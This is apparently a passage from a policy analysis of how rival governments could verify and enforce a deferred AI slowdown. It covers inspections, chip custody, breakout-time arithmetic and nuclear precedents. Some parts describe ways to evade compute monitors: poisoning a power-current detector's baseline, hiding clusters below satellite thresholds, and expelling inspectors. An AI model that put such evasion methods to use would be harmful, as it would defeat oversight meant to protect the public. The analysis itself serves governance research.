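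Beijing would not trust an evaluator paid by an American company, but the two governments could adapt Anthropic's idea by agreeing on a list of evaluators and assigning them by lot. Even that may be difficult. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models. If two companies under the same government could not quite agree to that, rival states will find it much harder to give evaluators access to models that are still secret.

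Whistleblower channels depend on employees knowing what their employer has told the inspectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests letting staff view some of these claims in confidence and meet inspectors regularly in person. If everyone attends these meetings, attendance doesn't reveal who reported a breach. Limiting the inspectors' questions to an agreed list would reduce the risk that employees give away unrelated secrets.

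### What early openness adds to a promise

Opening an AI program to rivals early does little to prove that a government is sincere, because the secrets it discloses are a sunk cost. If those secrets are worth 15, both types of state in the earlier game will disclose them.

An insincere state would also open its program to inspection. If inspections threatened its plans, it could drop them and keep the promise, which would leave it at −15, better than the −20 of a conflict. The rival therefore cannot tell from disclosure whether the state is sincere. Refusal is not clear evidence of insincerity either, because a sincere state would also refuse if its secrets were worth more than 20.

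Disclosures are more useful as a baseline, a record of normal activity that makes later concealment easier to spot. If a state declares 1 million chips and its suppliers deliver another 200,000 over the next year, inspectors should find 1.2 million at the end of that year. A state that first declared its chips when the trigger fired could leave some off the list. With early inspections, it would have to start hiding them years before it needed them. Large training runs are also legal before the trigger, so inspectors can learn what they look like while the state has less reason to disguise them.

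Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a baseline of this kind on a single Nvidia H200 chip. A sensor clamped to the chip's power supply recorded 23.4 hours of electric current. A detection program learned only from current recorded while the chip was idle or running a finished model. It then flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. When run continuously, it caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

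At that rate, 100,000 chips would set off more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A large training run should set off alarms on thousands of chips at once, so inspectors would have to look for that pattern. Kimpson also used a small model and did not test an operator who adjusted the disguise to beat the detector, as a government would.

A state could also corrupt the baseline. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the roughly 28 minutes of supposedly permitted activity that set the alarm threshold, and the monitor then failed to detect one kind of hidden training. It showed no visible fault and still detected undisguised training, so a simple test would not have exposed the trick. A government that already plans to renege therefore has a reason to cheat while inspectors are making their first recordings, and inspectors would need to control what the chips run during that time.

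Openness helps a deferred promise mainly by raising *q*, the chance that a breach is caught, which strengthens every penalty. The penalty *m* must be at least *V*/*q*, so when *V* is 60, raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the required penalty from 120 to 75. A state with only 100 to stake could therefore make its promise credible if *q* were 0.8, but not if it were 0.5.

Better detection achieves less if punishment stays uncertain. In the earlier example, only three quarters of detected breaches were punished, so even perfect detection would raise *q* only to 0.75 and leave the required penalty at 80. To reach 0.8, the states might have to detect 94 percent of breaches and punish 85 percent of those. Openness could also make punishment more likely, because a custodian or supplier can more easily act on records that both governments have accepted than on one government's secret intelligence.

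Good records could also protect a state that has kept its promise from being penalized by mistake. With a *q* of 0.5 and a 10 percent chance of a mistaken penalty, the required penalty was 150. If openness raised *q* to 0.8 and halved the chance of a mistake, the required penalty would fall to 80.

### What inspectors can do now and what needs years of work

Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' task into four parts. Inspectors must confirm that declared models came from the work the state reported, that those models obey the rules, that known data centers did no unreported work, and that the state has no hidden data centers. A cheater will exploit whichever part the inspectors do worst. If they would catch 95 percent of forbidden training runs in known data centers but only 30 percent in hidden ones, a cheating state will build a hidden one and face a 30 percent chance of being caught.

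Drawing on the existing literature and 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification.

| Layer | How it would reveal a breach | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into AI chips | Chips log their work for confidential analysis | Severe security problems remain, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Designers still have to build and test them; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
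| Physical sensors | Power use and other measurements show whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Technical problems remain, and analysis needs computers that both states trust |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report a breach deliberately | Could start soon, with unclear effectiveness |
| Interviews | Employees give a breach away through inconsistent answers | Could start soon, with unclear effectiveness |
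| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted communications expose a breach | Already available, but other countries may find the evidence hard to check |

In their view, a fully developed version of any layer could verify compliance by itself. Several weak layers could also combine to provide strong verification. If each of the six layers had an independent 25 percent chance of catching a breach, at least one would catch it 82 percent of the time. The chances would not be independent, however, since a government that can silence its employees can probably also coach them for interviews.

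The layers that depend on people work because frontier AI has needed large teams. Public lists include 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people had a 1 percent chance of reporting a breach, the chance of at least one report would be 94 percent, compared with 26 percent for a team of 30. Baker and colleagues warn that AI automation could shrink these teams, so this protection may weaken just as the trigger approaches. They expect some people to remain, such as managers and those who build and maintain data centers. A government would also choose its most loyal staff for a secret program.

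Inspectors could also start counting chips almost at once. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart propose that international inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to ensure that none leave. They judge that the vast majority of the methods they examined need years of research first, but that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where they wrote the study, points out in its March 2026 *Summary* of their work that remote location checks are not yet a safe substitute for inspectors, because a well-resourced attacker could extract a chip's secret key and fake its location. The institute adds that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, which makes triggers harder to measure.

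One of Scher and Thiergart's more promising methods would limit how fast data can move between groups of chips. Inspectors might let 128 chips communicate quickly but give the group only a slow connection to the outside. That connection could carry text answers to users, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when thousands train a model. They think the method would require only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need to see the equipment but not the code, so the state would reveal little about its models.

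*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it takes a great deal of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors who count the chips at a site do not know what those chips will compute after the visit.

For that reason, Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data center computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. They are more optimistic than Scher and Thiergart about equipment outside the chip, such as devices on network cables. They think engineers might design, build and install it in as little as several months of focused work. They would not rely on whistleblowers and interviews alone, because people may be unreliable and may leak secrets. If the trigger is only a year or two away, inspectors would probably have to start with chip counts, cameras and interviews,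 and add better methods as they became available.

The hardest part is finding hidden data centers. Satellites reliably find sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because such sites need large cooling equipment. One automated classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every site above that size in its sample and none below it. A hundred chips fit in an ordinary-looking shipping container.

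They also conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding the larger number would be difficult. Under the illustrative limit of 10²⁶ operations used earlier, 100,000 chips could complete a forbidden run in about a month, while 10,000 would need more than nine. A chip inventory would therefore be most useful if inspectors could check it against manufacturers' sales records, which may reveal that chips are missing even when nobody can find where they are.

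### Why inspection may reveal too much

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is so rare mainly because of a problem with monitoring. Monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's weapons to show that it is complying, but whatever it reveals may also help a rival to attack or overtake it. If no level of monitoring is both reassuring and safe enough, the states will not reach an agreement that both would otherwise want. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) applies this argument to AI.

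Suppose each state can stake 100, so that *q* must be at least 0.6 to deter a gain of 60. If inspections that thorough expose secrets worth 25, a sincere state will refuse them, because it would lose only 20 in a conflict. It would accept another method that achieved the same *q* while exposing secrets worth 10.

Vaynman and Volpe link the difficulty to how a technology is used. Inspectors have to look more closely when permitted and forbidden uses are hard to tell apart, and they see more secrets when the technology is used throughout a state's economy and armed forces. AI has both problems, since the same chips can train a forbidden model, answer customers' questions or analyze military intelligence. Katzke and Futerman conclude that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but they think controls on developing superintelligence could work even if states cannot perfectly resolve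 the tradeoff between close inspection and protecting secrets.

One reason they might be right is that, in the game, a government that expected to lose 50 instead of 20 from an unrestrained race would accept inspections that exposed secrets worth 25. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) similarly suggests that states are probably less willing to accept costly verification for AI than they were for nuclear weapons, because AI security has been a relatively low priority, but that this could change as the danger becomes more pressing.

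The main technical reply is to check a state's records without letting its rival read them. At the end of a training run, the state would use a mathematical function to compute a short fingerprint of the full record, and give its rival only the fingerprint. The fingerprint would not reveal the record, but any later change to the record would produce a different one. If inspectors chose to check the run, the state would load the record into the neutral data center that Harack and colleagues propose. Software approved by both states would check that the record matched the fingerprint, test the record and report only whether the run had obeyed the rules.

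This would suit a deferred commitment, because a state could hand over fingerprints from the day it signed while keeping the records private. But allowing the later checks is also a deferred promise. A government that reneges can refuse to load the records, and its rival cannot read them from the fingerprints alone.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway that would fingerprint all the data entering and leaving a data center. Optical splitters would let the operator confirm that inspectors received only fingerprints, and the two states would not have to trust the same processor. If an operator misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of catching it. The team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months.

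The gateway is meant to keep the results of secret training from leaving the building unnoticed, though it would not stop the training itself. It works only if someone also watches the building for hidden connections. Checking that a repeated computation matches the original is a separate problem, because AI models do not always produce exactly the same output twice.

Experts disagree about what such techniques can achieve. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, some recent chips can already run code that both parties have reviewed without showing either party the other's data, but this protection is unlikely to withstand every government. Estimates for developing verification hardware that rival states could rely on ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

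Some precautions need no new technology. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centers away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors see less of it. They also suggest that states consider delaying checks until the information being checked is less sensitive. A delay protects a state's lead but gives a cheater more time. If inspectors read training records six months late, they will learn of a five-month breakout after it has succeeded.

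Each government would also have to trust that the other had not designed the inspection tools to spy on it. Chinese and Western researchers have begun working on this together. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, examine how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. They say the methods vary in maturity and still need testing and discussion with public authorities and companies. Joint development could start before either government agreed to any inspections, so it would expose few secrets.

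### If a state expels the inspectors

A government that decides to renege could expel the inspectors on the day the trigger fires, as North Korea did with nuclear inspectors. The rival would immediately lose sight of what the chips were doing, because the sensors would stop reporting and records would stop reaching the neutral data center. If the government had secretly trained a forbidden model behind a gateway, it could then take the model out.

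The rival would still have the last chip count. If inspectors had found 1 million chips and the state could at most double its stock in a year, the state would have no more than about 1.4 million six months after the count. The rival could use that figure to estimate how quickly a breakout might succeed. Without the count, it might assume there were 3 million chips and overreact, or assume half a million and respond too late. The rival would also know which sites to watch by satellite, though satellites could not show what the machines were computing. Some employees who had met inspectors might still try to contact them, at much greater personal risk.

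Expelling inspectors is also hard to hide. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can treat refusal to cooperate as itself a violation. The rival would then not have to prove that forbidden training had begun. Detection would be almost certain, so *q* would depend mainly on whether anyone imposed the penalty.

The government would probably offer an excuse. It might accuse the inspectors of spying, and the accusation could be true. The agreement could let a state reject individual inspectors but require it to admit replacements within a week, so that a dispute over one person could not end the inspections. A gap of more than a week would count as a breach, whatever the reason.

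Expulsion would do the most harm to a state that had opened more than its rival. A government that never meant to keep its promise could study the other side's sites and methods for two years, then close its own. The two states would therefore want to open at the same pace and reveal their most damaging secrets last. They could sensibly exchange chip inventories first, because an inventory discloses relatively little and remains useful after an expulsion.

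## Testing each device against a state determined to break out

A rival that knows how many chips a state held when it expelled the inspectors can estimate how long a breakout would take. It also needs to know whether anyone could stop the breakout in that time, and whether the threatened penalty would make the state think again. Four questions cover this for any device:

1. What does the state still hold after it breaks the agreement?
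2. How long would it need to build the forbidden capability with what it holds?
3. How long do others need to notice and respond?
4. Does the penalty still matter to a state that expects to win?

A device works against a determined state if others can stop the breakout before it succeeds, or if the penalty deters even a government confident of success. A device that meets neither condition may still discourage milder cheating.

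*Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains that nuclear inspectors can decide how often to visit a country by calculating its breakout time, which is how long it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Inspectors already work with such figures, which they can estimate from the country's uranium stocks and enrichment plants. No comparable science exists for AI, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly and researchers do not understand well how training compute relates to performance. Any estimate of an AI breakout time is therefore much rougher than a nuclear one.

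### Breakout time when compute needs fall

If a project needs *N* unit-months of compute and the state keeps *H* units, a breakout takes *N*/*H* months. Suppose a unit is 5,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, the forbidden project needs 240 unit-months, and other countries need 6 months to stop a breakout. A state that owns 60 units could finish in 4 months. If it has placed 40 of them in another country's custody, it keeps 20 and needs 12 months, so the custody arrangement passes the test.

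Suppose that better algorithms cut the project's needs to a third within a year, from 240 unit-months to 80. The same 20 units would then finish the work in 4 months, 2 months before anyone can stop it. The device that passed at signing now fails, even though the state has added no chips and broken no rule. Keeping the breakout time at 6 months would mean limiting the state to 40 units at home at signing and about 13 a year later.

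The margin may be thinner than this even at the start. If the state could use each improvement as soon as it appeared, a breakout begun at signing would take about 8 months instead of 12. But a project also needs skilled people, data and electricity, and a shortage of any would slow it.

The calculation assumes that the state still has to train the forbidden model. If it trained one before its obligations began, its breakout time is close to zero, because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a single cluster of a few chips. Promising to delete the model would not reassure a rival, since *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. The trigger therefore has to fire before either state trains the model that the agreement forbids.

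### How fast compute needs are falling

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how quickly it reduces the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance. A threefold reduction in a year is toward the slow end of current estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that found a twofold to sixfold reduction each year. One estimate used in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, is that the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold reduction each year.

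More recent estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, or ninefold for the most efficient models of their time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The highest of these estimates, in MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, is that the compute needed halves every two months.

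The table applies these rates to the state that keeps 20 units.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Breakout time one year after signing | Time until a breakout takes less than 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6 months | 12 months |
| 2.7-fold | 4.5 months | 8.4 months |
| 3-fold (the example) | 4 months | 7.6 months |
| 6-fold | 2 months | 4.6 months |
| 10-fold | 1.2 months | 3.6 months |
| 60-fold | 6 days | 2 months |

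At every rate in the table, the device stops passing within a year. But the highest rates probably overstate what a breakout would gain. Epoch AI describes the evidence as shoddy, since developers often keep their training compute secret and the trends rest on few data points. It also attributes much of the progress to better data, including text that stronger models produce. In one early case, a small model kept 97 percent of a larger model's abilities with 3 percent of its training compute. A state trying to reach a capability that nobody has yet would have no stronger model to learn from, but a trailing state trying to match its rival's best model might. The highest estimates measure catching up, so they fit the trailing state better.

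An agreement that capped the size of training runs might itself slow the fall in compute needs. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), many measured algorithmic gains may come from growing compute budgets, because some improvements help large training runs far more than small ones. For example, the advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, over an older design grew from about 6-fold to 26-fold as researchers increased training compute thirtyfold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that the apparent gains would have been much smaller without rising compute.

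Automation, by contrast, would shorten the breakout time. When AI does half of all research, research moves twice as fast under the idealized formula, so a threefold fall each year would become ninefold and the breakout time after a year would drop to about 40 days. Barnett thinks that restraint lasting more than a few months would probably require some limits on research, and that limits on human researchers would achieve much less once AI could do their work. Barnett also considers the loss of control through algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. Governments cannot make people forget a better algorithm the way they can recall a chip.

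### The enforcement breaking point

As compute needs fall, inspectors have to find smaller clusters. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten introduced the term "enforcement breaking point" for the amount of compute at which a policy stops working. A ban on training runs above a certain size may be enforceable when a run needs 100,000 chips but not when it needs 1,000.

Enforcement can be divided into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, keeping new chips from escaping monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. Monitoring known chips still works even if fewer chips are enough to pose a danger, because inspectors watch each chip individually. So does tracking new chips, because only a few companies can make the essential parts. Finding hidden chips becomes impractical much sooner as the number needed to pose a danger falls.

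Cooling equipment reveals a site with 10,000 H100s, but at a site with 1,000 it looks like the equipment at a hospital or supermarket. Looking for smaller sites also means checking many more places. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts.

In the running example, a hidden project that had to finish within a year would need 20 units, or 100,000 H100s, at signing. If compute needs fell threefold a year, the project would need 33,000 H100s after one year, 11,000 after two, and fewer than 10,000 after about 25 months. If they fell tenfold a year, it would need only 10,000 after one year. A state could also spread the work over several buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that advances in distributed training will let many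 data centers act as one, so it recommends prioritizing chip tracking over searches for secret sites.

The figure of 10,000 is not a firm limit. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that it comes from a single open-source analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also analyze only detection, not the response that would follow. A cluster above the breaking point can still succeed if governments take too long to act on what they find.

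### Secret and open breakouts

A state that breaks out openly can use every chip it controls, but others know at once. Breaking out in secret gives it more time but limits it to the chips it can hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that its methods for detecting secret violations do not prevent open ones, so a device has to be tested against both.

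Suppose the state with 20 units at home can hide 5 of them, and its project now needs 80 unit-months. It would need 16 months using only the hidden units, or 4 months using all 20 openly. It could also work in secret on the 5 units for 8 months, completing half the project, and then use all 20 openly to finish the rest in 2 months. Rivals who needed 6 months to respond would be 4 months late, even if they noticed the open phase on its first day. At the original 240 unit-months, the same plan would leave 10 months of open work, which would give those rivals enough time to stop it.

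Response time therefore matters as much as detection time. In Gan's example, monitoring stays affordable for 18.9 months only if a government can restart its own program as soon as it detects a breakout. This falls to 14.8 months if restarting takes one month, and to 10.9 if it takes two. A fixed detection deadline also becomes too slow as the pause continues. Detecting a breakout after 10 months would be soon enough at the start of Gan's pause, when the follower needs 12 months to catch up, but too late a year into it, when the follower needs only 8.6.

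Some responses would take longer than the breakout itself. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's draft agreement to halt work on superintelligence would require a withdrawing state to spend 12 months helping to neutralize its AI chips. That could work for a government that follows the rules for leaving, but one that can finish a breakout in 4 months would refuse. The draft also provides for escalating measures against anyone racing for superintelligence, from sanctions to cyberattacks to seizing or disabling hardware. Against such a short breakout, governments would have to skip the sanctions and go straight to measures that risk war.

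### If the state expects to win

In the earlier calculations, a state that reneged received its gain and might then also pay a penalty. A state attempting a breakout gains only if it succeeds, and if it does, it may be strong enough to take its assets back or rich enough not to miss them. Suppose that success is worth 60, that the state succeeds with probability *w*, and that it pays the penalty *m* only if it fails. It is deterred only if

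*m* ≥ 60 × *w*/(1 − *w*).

With an even chance of success, a penalty of 60 is enough. At 80 percent the penalty has to be 240, and at 90 percent, 540. Governments act on their own estimate of *w*, so an overconfident government could ignore a penalty that should have deterred it. This adds to the power shift problem, since the state may also doubt that it will ever face the penalty.

A penalty works much better if it also makes success less likely. If losing 40 units of compute cut the chance of success from 80 to 40 percent, the penalty needed would fall from 240 to 40. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse go further and argue that an agreement has to prevent violations as well as deter them, because a catastrophe could make any later penalty irrelevant.

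A state's confidence depends partly on whether it leads or trails. In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. Those ideas run out as it closes the gap with a paused leader, so catching up takes 12 months. With as much compute as the leader, it would take only 4.4 months. But even if the follower broke out at the start and the leader kept its pause for the full 36 months, the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. A trailing state would therefore gain from a breakout only if a temporary lead were valuable in itself.

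A leading state only has to extend its lead until it is decisive. Gan considers a case in which this would take 12 months of full-speed development at the start of the pause. Because compute keeps growing, a breakout could make the same progress in 7 months after one year of the pause and in 3.9 months after two. A rival could resume development in response, but it would start from behind. Other states therefore need a way to slow a leader's breakout directly, whereas the prospect of the leader resuming development may deter a trailing state. The Technical Governance Team warns that a state may "dash for the finish line" if it believes it can finish before anyone stops it.

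### What held in North Korea, Iran and Ukraine

Seals and inspectors helped keep North Korea's plutonium program at Yongbyon frozen for eight years. North Korea agreed to the freeze in a 1994 deal with the United States, in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. About 8,000 spent fuel rods, containing enough plutonium for roughly half a dozen bombs, stayed in the country under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) seals.

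In October 2002, American officials accused North Korea of working secretly on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb, and in November the United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. In late December, North Korea broke the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. It announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and later said it had finished extracting the plutonium by the end of June.

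North Korea's breakout to bomb material took about six months. The seals gave the world prompt warning but left all the material in North Korean hands. Washington was preparing to invade Iraq and had already used its main penalty, halting oil shipments, over the uranium program. A military strike would have put Seoul, which lies within range of North Korean artillery, in great danger. The UN Security Council did not impose nuclear sanctions until October 2006, days after the first North Korean bomb test. The Technical Governance Team cites the crippling sanctions that followed as a good example of how to deal with such a state, but North Korea kept its weapons.

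The 2015 agreement with Iran also removed much of the material. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and put about two thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, into monitored storage. According to American officials, this lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year. The limits took effect in January 2016 and held for three and a half years.

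The United States left the agreement first, when a new president withdrew in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them. By April 2022 the White House estimated Iran's breakout time at a few weeks or less. Russia still had the exported uranium, but Iran had kept the machines and engineers it needed to make more.

The agreement's snapback clause, which returned UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted otherwise, could penalize only Iran and so did nothing to hold the United States to its promise. When Washington tried to use the clause in 2020, most Council members replied that it had given up that right by leaving the agreement. Britain, France and Germany triggered the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later despite Russian and Chinese objections, as the drafters had intended. But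 the three countries acted six years after Iran first exceeded the agreement's limits and two months after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. By then Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if it enriched the material further.

The bombing damaged Iran's facilities but also left inspectors much less able to tell what Iran still had. The IAEA has not had access to key sites since June 2025, and a second war, which began in February 2026, hit nuclear facilities again (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In June 2026, the agency's chief said a new deal gave inspectors access, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said the same week that there were no plans to let them in (The Express Tribune, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, 2026).

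The IAEA reported in September 2026 that it could not establish the size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026). Four Western governments were still demanding access on November 19 (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, 2026). In the preceding quarter, inspectors had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant (EconoTimes, *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access*, 2026). Nobody outside Iran can now calculate its breakout time with much confidence.

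When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine, but Ukraine could not launch them because Moscow kept the codes and command system. Estimates at the time of how long Ukraine would need to take control ranged from months to more than a year. Ukrainian factories had built some of the missiles, but Ukraine depended on Russia to service the warheads. In January 1994, Ukraine agreed to give up the warheads in return for reactor fuel, aid and security assurances. The last ones left by June 1996.

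The launch controls therefore held for about four and a half years, which gave the governments time to negotiate. The controls might have failed sooner against a state determined to break them. Ukraine never committed itself to doing so, and trying would have lost it the Western money and recognition it wanted. Ukraine also could not get back the warheads it gave up, but Russia could abandon the assurances it had given in return, which had no penalty attached, and it did so when it seized Crimea in 2014.

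### How the four devices compare

The next table uses the same state as before, which owns 60 units of compute and would need 240 unit-months to break out at signing. The breakout is open, and a device holds until the state can break out faster than others can stop it. Early transparency leaves the state all its chips, but is assumed to halve others' response time by letting them prepare.

| Device | Units the state can use | Breakout time at signing | Time others need | Holds for, if needs fall 3-fold a year | Holds for, if needs fall 10-fold a year |
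|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 4 months | 6 months | Fails at signing | Fails at signing |
| Custody of 40 units | 20 | 12 months | 6 months | 7.6 months | 3.6 months |
| Cut-off of new chips and parts | 60 | 4 months | 6 months | Fails at signing | Fails at signing |
| Cut-off of 40 rented units | 20 | 12 months | 6 months | 7.6 months | 3.6 months |
| Enforcement in all but 5 units | 5 | 48 months | 6 months | 22.7 months | 10.8 months |
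| Early transparency | 60 | 4 months | 3 months | 3.1 months | 1.5 months |

The durations depend on the invented starting figures, but the comparison shows how much depends on the compute that the state can still use.

The table below adds secret breakouts and shows whether each device would restrain a leading or a trailing state, assuming the device is fully in place and works as designed.

| Device and kind of breakout | What the state still holds | Effect on breakout time | Time others need | Holds a leading state? | Holds a trailing state? |
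|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custody, secret | Hidden chips, and use of its deposit until discovery | None | Long, since the custodian sees only the deposit | No | Perhaps, if it fears discovery |
| Custody, open | Chips at home, weights and staff | Longer, depending on how much compute is abroad | Short, if the host acts | Only if little compute remains at home | Probably, for a time |
| Cut-off, secret | Hidden chips and continuing supplies | None | Long, since the supplier has no reason to act | No | Perhaps, if it fears discovery |
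| Cut-off, open | Its own chips and stockpiles | Longer only if it used rented or shared compute | Hours for rented compute, months for parts | Rarely, since it tends to depend less on its rival | Probably, until it finds substitutes |
| Chip enforcement, secret | Unprotected chips | Much longer, unless it finds a flaw | Long, and longer if the rival must free its own chips | Yes, until it finds a flaw or compute needs fall too far | Yes, on the same conditions |
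| Chip enforcement, open | Unprotected chips, and locked chips it can try to free | Longer by the time needed to defeat the locks | Short to notice, but the rival's chips are also locked | Yes, on the same conditions | Yes, on the same conditions |
| Transparency, secret | Everything it can hide | Longer if it must avoid inspected sites | Shorter | No, without a separate penalty | Probably, if the leader can resume in time |
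| Transparency, open | Everything | None | No time to notice, and somewhat less to respond | No | Perhaps, if the leader can resume in time |

Custody works better against an open breakout than a secret one because the custodian can act only once it knows about the breakout. As with Iran's exported uranium, the state loses something real but keeps the means to replace it. A deposit of money or weights would work less well than one of chips because it would leave all 60 units at home. A leading state that expected to win within four months would also not care much about losing such a deposit.

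Cutting off supplies works least well against the leading state, which is the one that most needs restraining. If the United States led in AI and broke the agreement, its data centers would keep running without Chinese minerals. North Korea similarly lost its oil but still had everything it needed for a bomb. If China were behind and broke the agreement, it would immediately lose the computers it rented, but this would matter only if the United States had let it rent enough of them.

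Enforcement in chips is the only device that can restrain a state regardless of how it views the penalty. Like the Soviet launch controls, it separates having the equipment from being able to use it. Its success depends heavily on whether the locks survive. If the state found a flaw that freed all 60 units, its breakout time would fall from 48 months to 4, and the device would fail even at signing. If the rival's need to free its own chips raised the response time from 6 months to 12, the device in the example would hold for about 15 months instead of 23 at a threefold rate. Either way, for a slowdown to last several years, the number of unprotected chips would have to fall during it.

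Transparency helps most against a secret breakout. Suppose the state could hide 5 units, enough to break out in 48 months if it started at signing, and that others would take 18 months to notice and 6 to respond. If compute needs fell threefold a year, the agreement would hold for 7.6 months, after which the state could break out before others responded. If inspections cut the time to notice to 6 months, the agreement would hold for 15 months. In an open breakout, others already know what the state is doing, and inspectors can do little more than they did at Yongbyon, where they reported the broken seals and left.

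## Combining the devices before the trigger

None of the four devices alone is likely to hold a determined state to its commitment for several years. But they fail in different ways, so two rivals have good reason to set up more than one while they wait for the trigger. Patell and Guest recommend layering the restraint measures they consider most practical, such as diplomacy and rules on how the government uses AI. They expect any one of these to be inadequate but think several together may be enough.

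Penalties can add up in the same way. Suppose reneging is worth 60, and a state that reneged would lose 35 in forfeited chips, 20 in rented computing and 10 in reputation. No single loss would deter it, but the total of 65 would. This works only if one breach brings all three losses, so the custodian and the supplier would have to accept the same ruling.

### A schedule for the two states

Suppose the two states sign when AI does about a quarter of all AI research and expect its share to reach half, which is the trigger, two years later.

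| When | What both states do |
|---|---|
| At signing | Publish their chip totals; agree how to measure the trigger, what counts as a breach and who settles disputes; set money aside to protect the custodian |
| Months 1 to 6 | Admit inspectors, who count chips and record normal activity; design the enforcement devices together |
| Months 6 to 12 | Send chips into custody in matched shipments; start fitting devices to existing chips |
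| Months 12 to 18 | Finish fitting the devices; load the slowdown rule and rehearse it |
| Months 18 to 24 | Shorten the certificates that keep the rule dormant from three months to two weeks |
| At the trigger | Let the certificates lapse, so that the slowdown begins; leave the deposits and inspectors in place |
| During the slowdown | Review the rules every year; take back deposits in stages if the gain from reneging falls |

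The schedule for the devices is optimistic, since even retrofits need designs that nobody has finished. The trigger may also come early. If it came in month 8, the states would have a chip count, working inspections and part of a deposit, all of which are useful even when incomplete. A half-tested lock would not be useful, which is another reason to leave chip enforcement until later. The states could also tie the later steps to AI's measured share of research instead of the calendar, for example by starting shipments when that share reaches 30 percent.

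### Why the order matters

The chip count has to come before custody. In the earlier example, a state that deposits 40 of its 60 units of compute needs 12 months for a breakout. But if it owns 80 and declared only 60, a breakout takes 6 months, and others need at least that long to respond.

Secure hardware has to come before dormant rules, because a state can replace a rule stored in ordinary firmware. Each government would also want to test the hardware before giving its rival any power to slow its chips.

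The states should define the trigger early, while neither knows which definition will favor it. If a government learned in month 20 that its laboratories had automated coding much faster than anything else, it would want a definition that gave coding little weight. Patell and Guest raise a similar problem with weapons that would lock themselves against offensive use, where each side has an incentive to argue for conditions it privately knows it can fool.

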